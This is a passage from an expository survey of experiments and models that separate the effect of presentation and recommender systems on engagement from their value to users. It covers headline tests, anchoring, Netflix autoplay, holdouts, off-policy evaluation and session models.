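The explanation that comes with a recommendation ("because you liked these other books") is part of the frame too, and a shop might simply keep whichever explanation sells the most. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a different standard in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005). A participant rates a book after seeing only the explanation, then tries the book and rates it again. The quantity of interest is the gap:

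$$d=r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}$$

If an explanation promotes the book, the average gap is positive, because people expect more than they get. If it informs them, the average gap is close to zero.

However, the average gap can be zero even when an explanation doesn't help the reader choose a book. Suppose a reader ends up rating three books 1, 3 and 5. If the explanation is so bland that the reader guesses 3 every time, the gaps are 2, 0 and −2, which average zero. With a better explanation, the reader might guess 2, 3 and 4, which also gives an average gap of zero but puts the books in the right order. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also measured how closely the guesses correlated with the final ratings.

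In one study, people overestimated books when the explanation showed how similar users had rated them. Explanations based on the books' content gave people more accurate expectations. Earlier research had found ratings from similar users to be especially persuasive, so a shop that chose explanations by how much they increased sales could easily have picked the one that misled its customers most.

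This design has everyone try the item, including people the explanation would have put off, so different frames can't attract different readers. However, people may stick to their first rating to seem consistent, which would hide part of the gap. An experimenter can check for this by having a random half of the participants skip the first rating.

### What headline trials have found

People choose search results by their titles and short summaries. In *Beyond position bias* (2010), Yue, Patel and Roehrig reported experiments on Google's search engine in which clicks favoured results with more attractive titles. According to the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), the work looked at how bolding words in the title and summary changed click rates. Bold type doesn't improve the page behind the link, but search engines use it for words that match the query, so it can help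 people see which result fits. A higher click rate is good evidence of bias only if the results being compared are equally relevant.

The largest public collection of headline experiments comes from Upworthy, an American site that became famous in 2013 for its enticing headlines. Its editors wrote several "packages" for each article, usually a headline with an image, and the software showed each visitor one at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 of these tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, covering 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks.

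*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of the tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are proportional, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would add about 0.03 percentage points. Differences between whole headlines could be much larger. Four headlines for a story about a small girl's answers to questions about cartoon children had click rates from 0.66% to 1.10%.

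However, Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not the individual words in them. An editor who made a headline more negative probably changed other things too, such as how much of the story it gave away, so the 2.3% may be partly due to those changes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which compares headlines that ask a question with headlines that don't in 417 of Upworthy's tests, accounts for this by treating the result as the effect of a question headline as a whole.

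The tests in the archive also did not always use a full factorial design, which would pair every headline with every image. An editor with four headlines and two images might have tested only four of the eight possible packages, so the best package might have won because of its image. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing only headlines that appeared with the same image. Editors also watched the results as they came in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

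Some of the tests may not have been properly random. Matias (2024) describes how an outside scientist noticed that the numbers of views in some tests were oddly unequal. The most likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. From June 2013 to January 2014, it seems to have served everybody the same stored version of each page until that copy expired, then switched to another version. Lunchtime readers might therefore have seen one headline and evening readers another. The fault may have affected 22% of the tests. The research teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

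A more basic limitation is that the archive doesn't record what happened after the click, so B's vivid headline and A's would both appear in it as winners. Readers may have grown tired of the style. Click rates fell over the life of the site, and Robertson and colleagues infer that the headlines worked best while they were new. But the audience and the stories were changing too, so disappointment is only one possible reason for the fall. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* recounts that Facebook changed its ranking in November 2016 to curb clickbait. By then many publishers had copied Upworthy.

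### Clickbait or just a better headline

A publisher could object that a headline is also information, and that people may click a good one more often because it tells them what the article is about. Some of Upworthy's tests fit this explanation. In one, the more informative headline had over four times the click rate of another. It described a woman raped at work whose boss tried to silence her, and 0.92% of viewers clicked it. The other was a request for twelve minutes in support of the troops, with no reason given, and 0.21% clicked it.

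*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) examines how generally "curiosity gap" headlines work. These headlines hold back enough to make people want the rest, and publishers had long believed in them. Nine earlier results from laboratory and field experiments were mixed. Such headlines did worse than plain summaries in three, did better in two, and showed no clear difference in four.

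Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored headlines by how concrete their words were, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and compared headlines with the same image in 8,977 Upworthy tests. More concrete headlines got more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague on average (below 2.58), but fewer clicks where they were already concrete (above 3.06). At the vague extreme, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one.

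The objection is partly right, since a headline can lose clicks by saying too little. But only 8.7% of the tests were in the range where more detail helped, while 50.9% were in the range where it hurt. An editor at Upworthy who cared only about clicks would usually have done better to leave something out. These readers had already come to a site known for such headlines, and people elsewhere may have less patience for them. Concreteness is also only a rough measure of how much information a headline gives. The concreteness scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of how concrete the headlines were, and a concrete headline can still be false.

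The factorial test handles the objection better than any analysis of wording, because nobody has to decide in advance which headlines are clickbait. An informative headline attracts people who will like the article and puts off those who won't, so it raises the ratio of welcome to unwelcome clicks, while clickbait lowers it. But the test will undervalue headlines that give the whole of the news unless the app also questions some of the people who didn't click. "Council votes to keep library open", for example, may get few clicks and still be exactly what people wanted to know.

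Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, tried to remove the effect of clickbait without running an experiment. Their model predicts a user's interest from everything known about an item, then makes a second prediction from only what the user can see before clicking, such as the title and cover image. The final score is the difference:

$$\text{score}=s(\text{user},\text{item},\text{frame})-s(\text{user},\text{frame alone})$$

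If B's full score is 0.12, with 0.09 of that from its headline and picture alone, and A's scores are 0.15 and 0.06, then B is left with 0.03 and A with 0.09, which puts A well ahead. Wang and colleagues tested how well the method predicted clicks that users followed with a "like", and it did better than ordinary click models on two datasets. Clicks followed by a "like" are a more sensible target than clicks alone, but most users leave no such feedback, and the test ignored their clicks.

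However, the subtraction can't distinguish an honest headline from a misleading one. If an excellent article has a title that accurately describes it, much of its appeal will be visible in the title, and the method will penalise it. The method also needs data that reflect the content's quality, which are easier to get for a video's images and sound than for the truth of a news story.

### Ratings on display

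Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to each item, then ask users for their own. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether the predicted rating affects the one users give. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films. Some saw an accurate prediction, and others saw one that the researchers had raised or lowered. Users' new ratings shifted towards the prediction they saw. Users also seemed to sense that something was wrong, and were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate.

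Adomavicius and colleagues found the same effect, known as anchoring, in the laboratory experiments of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Participants watched a television programme or read jokes, and gave higher ratings when the system had shown them a higher predicted rating. The effect grew roughly in proportion to how much the researchers had changed the prediction. It was weaker when participants had reason to doubt the system, which suggests that they treated the number as advice and not just as an anchor.

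A simple formula shows what this does to the data. Let $q$ be the rating a user would give without seeing a prediction, $m$ the number displayed and $b$ the strength of the pull:

$$r=q+b(m-q)$$

Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars, the screen shows a predicted rating of 4, and $b$ is 0.3 (an invented figure). The viewer then gives 3.3, so the prediction appears wrong by only 0.7 stars when it was wrong by a full star. This makes the recommender look more accurate than it is, and engineers who retrain it on the new ratings are training it partly on its own errors. Anchoring would also spoil a before-and-after test, so participants shouldn't be able to see anyone's rating when they give their own.

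It is less clear whether a high displayed rating makes people enjoy a film more or only changes what they report. An experiment could test this by showing the rating to some people before the film and to others only when they rate it. If the displayed rating affects enjoyment, the first group's ratings should shift more than the second group's.

### What other people liked

Download counts, likes and upvotes are also part of the frame, but their effect is hard to separate from that of quality because good items earn high counts. Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a website where visitors could listen to and download songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw no download counts. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of several separate "worlds", each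 showing only the downloads made in that world.

Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. Visible download counts also widened the gap between hits and flops. Quality still mattered, since the songs people liked best without seeing counts seldom did badly and those they liked least seldom did well, but luck played a large part in how the songs in between did. The effects were stronger when the site also sorted the songs by downloads, which adds a position effect to the effect of the displayed count.

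In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news discussion site a single upvote or downvote. Because these votes were assigned at random, they were unrelated to the comments' quality, and any effect on later votes came from presentation alone. Comments given an upvote ended with higher scores than comments left alone. The downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to offset them with upvotes.

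The Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues found no such effect. Some participants saw the numbers of upvotes and comments on each post, and others saw the same posts without them. The numbers affected neither which posts people chose nor how they rated them for relevance, trustworthiness or quality. But every post came from Reddit's feed of popular posts, so all of them had already done well, and 40,000 upvotes may not look very different from 25,000. That is a different situation from seeing one vote on a new comment. The participants were also choosing what to read, while Muchnik and colleagues measured voting, which people may do partly to agree with each other.

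### Switching off autoplay

When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. Schaffner and colleagues tested how this affects viewing in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). In the summer of 2023, they recruited regular American users and told a randomly chosen half to turn autoplay off. A browser extension checked the setting, and after 10 to 17 days the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers. The final sample had 38 people in each group.

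The researchers compared each group with its own viewing over the previous six months, when participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day, and then compared the two changes:

$$\text{change with autoplay off}-\text{change with autoplay on}=-21.0\ \text{minutes a day}$$

Daily viewing rose in both groups, probably because taking part in the study made people think about Netflix. It rose by less in the group that turned off autoplay, so the 21-minute difference does not mean that those people cut their viewing. The result for single sittings is easier to interpret, because sittings stayed about as long as before with autoplay on and became shorter with it off, a difference of 17.6 minutes. With autoplay off, the pause between videos also grew by 24 seconds. The time between sittings did not change detectably, so people don't seem to have made up for shorter sittings by coming back sooner.

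The trial was small, and its significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. The tests compare each group's average during the study with the same group's averages in earlier, overlapping periods. This shows how much these participants' viewing varies from week to week, but not how differently another 38 people might have responded. The researchers also had to remove some participants who failed to turn autoplay off, which could have made the autoplay-off group more cooperative than the other.

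Netflix's records can't show whether anybody was watching. Several participants said they put Netflix on to fall asleep or as background noise, so some of the 21 minutes may have played while the person was asleep. Netflix would still count those minutes as engagement.

The trial shows that autoplay affected viewing time, but it didn't measure whether people welcomed the additional episodes, and the surveys before and after were mixed. Beforehand, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, yet 62% disagreed with a statement in favour of autoplay, although they all had it on. After the trial, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, often because they didn't want to reach for the remote. About a third planned to leave it off, including one who had noticed that pressing the button made them count the episodes.

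None of them knew the results when they answered, and someone who wants autoplay back might feel differently on learning that it goes with longer sittings. Or they might not, since convenience is worth something. When Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 American YouTube users, autoplay and recommendations were the features that did most to make people feel less in control, while search and playlists helped. Better evidence on value would come from asking viewers the next morning, in both groups, whether they were glad they had watched the last episode. (Regret and self-control need more careful measurement than one question can provide.)

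### A different frame for each user

In the tests described so far, everyone in a group saw the same frame. But Netflix has chosen each film's picture separately for each member since at least 2017. A person who watches romances may see the film's couple, while a person who watches comedies sees its comedian. Language models make this possible for headlines too, because they can write a new one for every reader at little cost.

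The average effect of a frame can then be badly misleading. Suppose half of users like romances, half like comedies, and a film is a comedy with a brief love story. Romance fans click a picture of the couple 10 times per 100 views and a picture of the comedian 6 times. For comedy fans the numbers are reversed. Each picture averages 8 clicks, so an ordinary A/B test finds no difference, although the choice of picture strongly affects how often each group clicks. A personalised system shows each group the picture it clicks more often and gets 10 clicks per 100 views.

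Suppose people are asked afterwards which clicks were welcome. Comedy fans welcome 8 of their 10 clicks on the comedian. Romance fans welcome only 3 of their 10 clicks on the couple, because the film has so little romance in it, but would have welcomed 4 of their 6 clicks on the comedian. Compared with showing everyone the comedian, personalising the picture raises clicks from 8 to 10 on average but lowers welcome clicks from 6 to 5.5. The loss is entirely among romance fans, whose welcome clicks fall from 4 to 3. An operator who looked only at the overall figures would see a small decline and might attribute it to chance.

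The operator can't use ordinary logs to separate the effect of the picture from the taste of the viewer, because the software shows the picture of the couple to the people it expects to click on it. To separate the two, the operator has to choose the picture at random for some users in each group and compare clicks and later judgements within the group. The operator should fix the groups before seeing the results, since anyone who searches through enough groups will by chance find one that looks harmed.

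Even when a test chooses one frame for everybody, the result can depend on who is visiting the site at the time. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity was spreading, the celebrity's admirers could make up most of the visitors for a day. The winning headline for an article on another subject might then be the one that appealed to those admirers.

Recent work on machine-written headlines has focused on predicting clicks without testing on people. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) gives language models pairs of Upworthy headlines and asks which got more clicks. It also has a model study past winning headlines and describe the kind of reader who chose them, then uses that description as a simulated reader. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compares a panel of simulated readers, each with an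 age group, gender and news habits, against one "typical" American reader of 2014. Each simulated reader rates how likely it is to click from 0 to 1.

These simulations could make testing faster and spare real readers the worst headlines. However, the prompts in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* say the tests took place on Facebook, when Upworthy ran them on its own site, so the models may be simulating a somewhat different audience. More importantly, all this work uses the real click rate as its standard of success, so a headline generator that learned from a perfectly accurate simulated reader would always give B its sensational headline.

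If each machine-written headline goes to only one person, the operator can't compare individual headlines. It can still compare ways of producing them by randomly giving some users generated headlines and others the editor's, then counting welcome clicks per 100 views in each group. For a regular reader, it can also switch between the two at random from one article to the next. After several hundred articles, the difference in that person's clicks and answers begins to show how they respond to generated headlines in general, but not how they would have responded to a different headline on a particular morning. The operator could use the same data to find the readers who are easiest to lure.

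## How much engagement the recommender causes

About 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation, according to a 2015 paper. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, apply this share to the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026. The share doesn't measure how much less people would have watched without recommendations. Recommendations take up most of the home page, so someone who has already decided on a film will often see it there and click.

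Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, use the term "convenience clicks" for clicks on recommendations that lead to pages users would have visited anyway. For example, a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks it. If the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommender saved some typing but didn't cause the visit. The better a recommender predicts what people want, the more of these clicks it gets.

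Recommendations can also draw clicks away from the rest of a site. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a new method at Google News that raised the click rate on recommendations by around 30% among fairly active users. Total clicks on the site did not rise, because the extra clicks on recommendations replaced clicks elsewhere on the page.

### Holding some users back

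The most direct way to measure caused engagement is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older or simpler system while everyone else gets the current one. The estimate is

$$\text{caused engagement}=\bar Y_{\text{current}}-\bar Y_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is average engagement per user across the whole service, including searches and direct visits. Counting only clicks on recommendations would let the convenience clicks back in.

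The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day in the news app, 24 of them on articles they reached through a recommendation, and the operator runs four holdouts at once:

| What the holdout group gets | Minutes a day | Minutes caused | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's recommender | 29.7 | 0.3 | 1% |
| The same popular stories for everyone | 27 | 3 | 10% |
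| Newest stories first | 26 | 4 | 13% |
| No list, only search and section menus | 21 | 9 | 30% |

All of these answers are correct, and none is close to 24 minutes. An operator can quote the 1%, which measures the effect of a year of engineering, when it is accused of hooking its users, and the 30% when it talks to investors. The 30% is also hard to interpret, because some people in that group will have left because the empty front page irritated them, and an app that had never had a list would probably have built better menus.

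Results from real comparisons vary just as much. Jannach and Jugovac report that personalised recommendations on Google News got 38% more clicks than a list of popular stories, although the popular list did better on some days with big celebrity news. In another news trial, random recommendations had a higher click rate than the most popular stories. An online DVD retailer sold 35% more with recommendations based on other customers' purchases than with none, but recommending only what customers had recently viewed slightly reduced sales.

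Netflix ran a holdout experiment on 8.56 million subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released over the 60 days. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched anything by 0.21%. These effects are small partly because the older recommender was never more than two months out of date.

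### Traffic shocks on Amazon

Outsiders can't run a holdout, and operators may not want to. Sharma and colleagues instead used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014.

The researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped. When the writer George Saunders went on television to promote a new book, for example, more people visited its page, and some clicked on recommendations there for his older books. Those clicks alone don't show that the recommendations created extra interest, because the broadcast may have made viewers want the older books too. The researchers therefore used only cases where direct traffic to the recommended products, from searching and browsing, stayed roughly flat. They assumed that demand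 for those products was then flat too, so any additional clicks on the recommendations happened because more people saw them.

Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations a day, and then one day gets 1,000 visits and 39 clicks. The causal click rate is

$$\hat\rho=\frac{39-12}{1{,}000-100}=3\%$$

On an ordinary day, the recommendations therefore cause at most 3% of 100, or 3 of the 12 clicks. The other 9 come from people who wanted the recommended product anyway, and their number didn't grow with the crowd. (The traffic figures are invented, but a rate of about 3% and a share of about a quarter are what the study found.)

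Sharma and colleagues counted a day's traffic to a product as a shock if it was at least five times each of the product's median, the previous day's traffic and the previous week's average. They found 4,774 shocks, of which 4,314 also passed the check for flat demand. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, so if recommendations caused a quarter of those visits, they would have caused roughly 8% of all visits to product pages. This is close to the result of a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

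The estimate could be off in either direction. Sharma and colleagues think it is too high, because people would search harder if all the recommendations disappeared rather than just one. But a strict check for flat demand tends to select products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. E-books were over-represented among the shocks, and the study covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which are the same for every visitor. The result may not apply to a personalised video feed, whose users often aren't looking for anything specific.

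### Using one ranking's logs to judge another

An operator can also estimate how a new ranking would do before anyone sees it. Off-policy evaluation reweights the logs of the old system, much as inverse-propensity weighting corrects clicks for position, but the weights now compare how often each system would show an item:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x_t)}\,y_t$$

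Here $a_t$ is the item that user $t$ saw, $x_t$ is what the system knew about that user, $y_t$ is the resulting engagement, and each $\pi$ is a system's probability of showing that item to that user.

Suppose the old system put article A in slot 1 for a random 2,000 of 10,000 users and article B there for the other 8,000. A got 300 clicks and B got 960. A proposed system would show A to 75% of users and B to the other 25%. Each click on A counts as 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 clicks, and each click on B as 0.25/0.80 = 0.3125. The weighted total is 1,125 + 300 = 1,425, so the new system should have a click rate of 14.25%, up from 12.6%.

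This works only if the old system chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. If it always showed B to a certain kind of reader, the log has no data on how those readers respond to A. Whole lists are even harder to evaluate, because ten articles can appear in 3.6 million orders. Hardly any logged list will match the one the new system would have shown, and the few matches get enormous weights. Analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming that clicks in one slot don't depend on what is in the others, but that assumption contradicts the cascade model.

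Even a good estimate from logged data covers only the immediate response of people used to the old system, not whether they would come back the next day. If everyone in the log was shown a list of recommendations, no reweighting can recover what people do without one. Jannach and Jugovac report that Netflix's researchers found that tests on historical data predicted A/B test results less well than they would have liked.

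### A model of what viewers choose

Structural models fill in the missing comparisons with assumptions about how people choose. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, assume that each Netflix title has a certain attraction for each viewer on each day:

$$u=\text{taste}+\text{recommendation bonus}+\text{chance}$$

In the model, each viewer watches the title with the highest $u$, or nothing. The researchers estimated taste from what each person had watched before, and the bonus from partly random differences in what Netflix recommended to viewers who looked alike in the system's data. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by two million Americans, then simulated different recommendations to estimate how often people would still watch something.

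About 80% of Netflix viewing comes through recommendations, but in a simulation, replacing them with random titles reduced engagement by 16%. People in the simulation could still search and resume what they had already started. Engagement fell by 12% when everyone got the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorisation, a technique Netflix used about ten years ago.

To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users, showing each group more of some kinds of title and less of others. The model's predictions of where viewing would go correlated at 0.86 with where it went. But those changes were modest, and the data include nothing close to a home page of random titles. Zielnicki and colleagues add that the bonus reflects viewers' existing trust in the recommendations. Random lists would presumably destroy that trust, so the real losses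 would probably be larger.

The model also splits the gap between how often people watch a title Netflix recommends to them and how often an average viewer would watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap is because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 42% is because recommendations have more effect on the people Netflix picks.

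### Why recommendations change choices

A recommendation might work by reminding people that a film exists, or by changing how good they expect the film to be. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these explanations in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them at random into three sets of equal predicted quality. The site could recommend films from the first set. It never recommended films from the second set, but asked about some of them in surveys that showed the poster and title. It neither recommended nor asked about films from the third set.

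Over six months in 2021, the 1,006 users in the main analysis watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about and 3.0% of those it could recommend. Reminding users of a film therefore had a small effect on whether they watched it, and recommending it had a much larger one.

The surveys asked users how they expected to rate each film and how sure they were. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. When they had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectation towards the site's predicted rating. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Asking about a film without recommending it had no such effect. The researchers conclude that recommendations work largely by giving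 people information.

A shift in users' beliefs doesn't show whether the recommendations informed or misled them, since we would expect both good and misleading advice to cause one. The home page displayed the predicted rating, and in the earlier MovieLens experiment by Cosley and colleagues, users' ratings moved towards the displayed prediction even when it was false. Recommended films may also have been on screen longer than films in a survey, so beliefs may not explain all of the difference between 1.4% and 3.0%.

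*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) proposes a stricter standard, which values a recommendation by how much better off it leaves users than they would have been with their own choice. Recommending a film that someone was about to watch is accurate but has no value by this standard. Applying the standard requires data on what people expected beforehand, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes such data public.

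### What a short test misses

People may try a redesigned feed because it is new and lose interest after a week. They may also need months to learn whether a list is worth reading. An operator can measure both effects by giving the new system to random groups at different times. If one group gets it in January and another in March, any difference between them in March comes from how long they have had it. In the Netflix holdout, Aridor and colleagues found that the gains stayed level or grew over the 60 days, so novelty probably doesn't explain them.

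A test can also misestimate the recommender's effect because its groups affect each other. On a marketplace, customers with the better recommender may book the best plumbers first, leaving worse ones for the control group and exaggerating the benefit. On a video platform, the recommender may learn from one group's clicks and apply what it learns to both groups, which makes the difference between them look too small. Assigning whole cities or communities to one group or the other reduces this interference but leaves far fewer units to compare.

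The recommender also changes during a test, because engineers keep retraining it on what users do. A test that ends when the intervention ends can miss the effects of that retraining.

### Reminders to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get viewers to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the campaign.

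The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from April 29 to May 6. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear, and it stopped once the user received one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed very little of anyone's feed. The researchers followed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

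During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, the estimated increase in late-night use was 93%. That percentage is relative to the average user, and these people were already up at that hour, so the increase relative to their own habits was probably smaller.

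After the bonus campaign ended, total use remained about 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the software had rarely shown celebrity videos to some of the people who would have liked them, so it had no data with which to correct this. The reminders produced that data, and the next version of the model used it to choose more appealing videos. The make-up of the feed changed in a way that fits this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos among recommendations rose by 3.9% of its previous level, anime by 2.5% and sports by 1.3%, while the shares of books and current affairs fell. Categories that the recommender had often shown celebrity fans before the campaign tended to gain most. Live-stream viewing,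 which a different part of the platform handles, didn't change.

However, the researchers inferred the retraining from the feeds and did not observe it directly. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than the share of games. Perhaps the reminders kept people up late, when they tend to watch games and anime. Users also became more likely to watch what the platform served them in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to the platform choosing better videos within each category, but the users could also have changed. The researchers' account predicts the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

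The platform could have settled the question by leaving the campaign's data out of the model's training for a random half of the campaign group. If late-night use had stayed high only in the other half, the recommender would have been responsible. Under either explanation, the campaign caused the lasting increase, because users were assigned to it at random. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because the control group's feeds came from models trained partly on the campaign group's behaviour.

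### Simulating a different feed

Some questions are about a whole platform, and comparing individual users can't answer them. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a simulation of Italian public debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. It predicts how often each user retweets each politician or news outlet in a month by multiplying three quantities:

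$$\text{expected retweets}=\nu_u\,q_{ul}\,p_{ul}$$

Here $\nu_u$ is the number of posts that user $u$ sees, $q_{ul}$ is the share of those posts that come from account $l$, and $p_{ul}$ is the chance that the user retweets a post from that account after seeing it. This separates seeing from retweeting, much as the position-based model separates looking from clicking. Twitter's data didn't include views, so the researchers inferred all three quantities from the previous month's retweets and the accounts' posting activity, using six adjustable parameters.

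In 54 of 55 months, the model described users' retweets better than repeating the previous month's retweets did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. This is a fairly easy test because the researchers tuned the model's six parameters to the same month it was describing.

They then simulated a chronological feed by showing users only posts from accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much those accounts posted. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user a month, from an estimated 11 to 52, though it rose in about a third of the simulations. In every simulation, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. Even with only 10% of users on the chronological feed, this overlap increased in 86% of simulations.

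These results depend heavily on some of the model's assumptions. The simulated users see as many posts under either feed, so the model can't capture any engagement a ranking causes by keeping people on the site longer. Users can retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, and politicians and newspapers don't change what they post. Pisani and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A simulation like theirs can show that a change in ranking could plausibly alter the structure of a debate, and it can easily compare many rankings to find the ones worth testing on people, but it can't establish how people would respond.

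### More hours, for better or worse

Suppose a holdout finds that the current recommender adds 40 minutes of viewing to each of two people's evenings. One discovered a documentary series that she will recommend to her friends, and the other had meant to stop watching at eleven. Each person's extra 40 minutes raises $\bar Y_{\text{current}}$ by the same amount.

The Netflix holdout measured a few things besides viewing hours. The group with the improved recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or in full, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs up. But the share of titles that earned a thumbs up fell slightly, perhaps because people were also watching things they cared about less. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate what the recommendations are worth to viewers, since the same increase in viewing could have several causes with different implications for viewers'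 welfare. Luo and colleagues had no data on whether people slept less or enjoyed their evenings more.

Causing little engagement isn't evidence of low value either. The shopper who would have found the hat anyway was still spared a search. If a better recommender helped people find what they wanted in five minutes instead of twenty, and they then closed the app, a holdout would show that it had reduced engagement by fifteen minutes.

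## Measuring value separately from engagement

Researchers need evidence besides viewing time to distinguish a viewer who discovered a good series from one who stayed up later than intended. They have asked people about individual posts, looked for rare signals such as complaints, let people limit their own use, counted how many people return, and estimated how much people would have to be paid to leave. Each measure can go wrong, and a model of how someone can spend longer on a service and get less out of it makes it easier to see where.

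### Two processes in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the user as an impulsive process and a deliberate one, which share control of a session. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy but can measure only how long they stay, like a party host who keeps refilling the bowl of potato chips because guests keep emptying it.

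After each item, the user has a probability $p$ of feeling an urge for one more and carrying on without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The content's "span", $q$, is the probability that the user would still want more on reflection. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average until the user would no longer want more on reflection, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth $W$.

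A session then has two parts. The user wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. After that the user stays only as long as the urges keep coming, which adds $p/(1-p)$ items and loses $W$ on each. The expected value $S$ and length $T$ of a session are therefore

$$S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A higher $p$ makes the session longer and the user worse off. If $S$ would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

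For example, let $\bar v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, so that the user wants ten items:

| Moreishness $p$ | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 expected | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Down to the fourth row, every change would look like a success in an A/B test. Then the user quits "cold turkey", which the platform could not have predicted from the earlier session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if content differs only in moreishness, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user exactly as well off as not using the platform.

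The platform could also have lengthened sessions from 11 items to 19 by finding content with a longer span. Keeping $p$ at 0.5 and raising $q$ to about 0.944 gives the same 19 items, but a net value of 17 instead of 1. The platform therefore can't tell from session length which change it has made.

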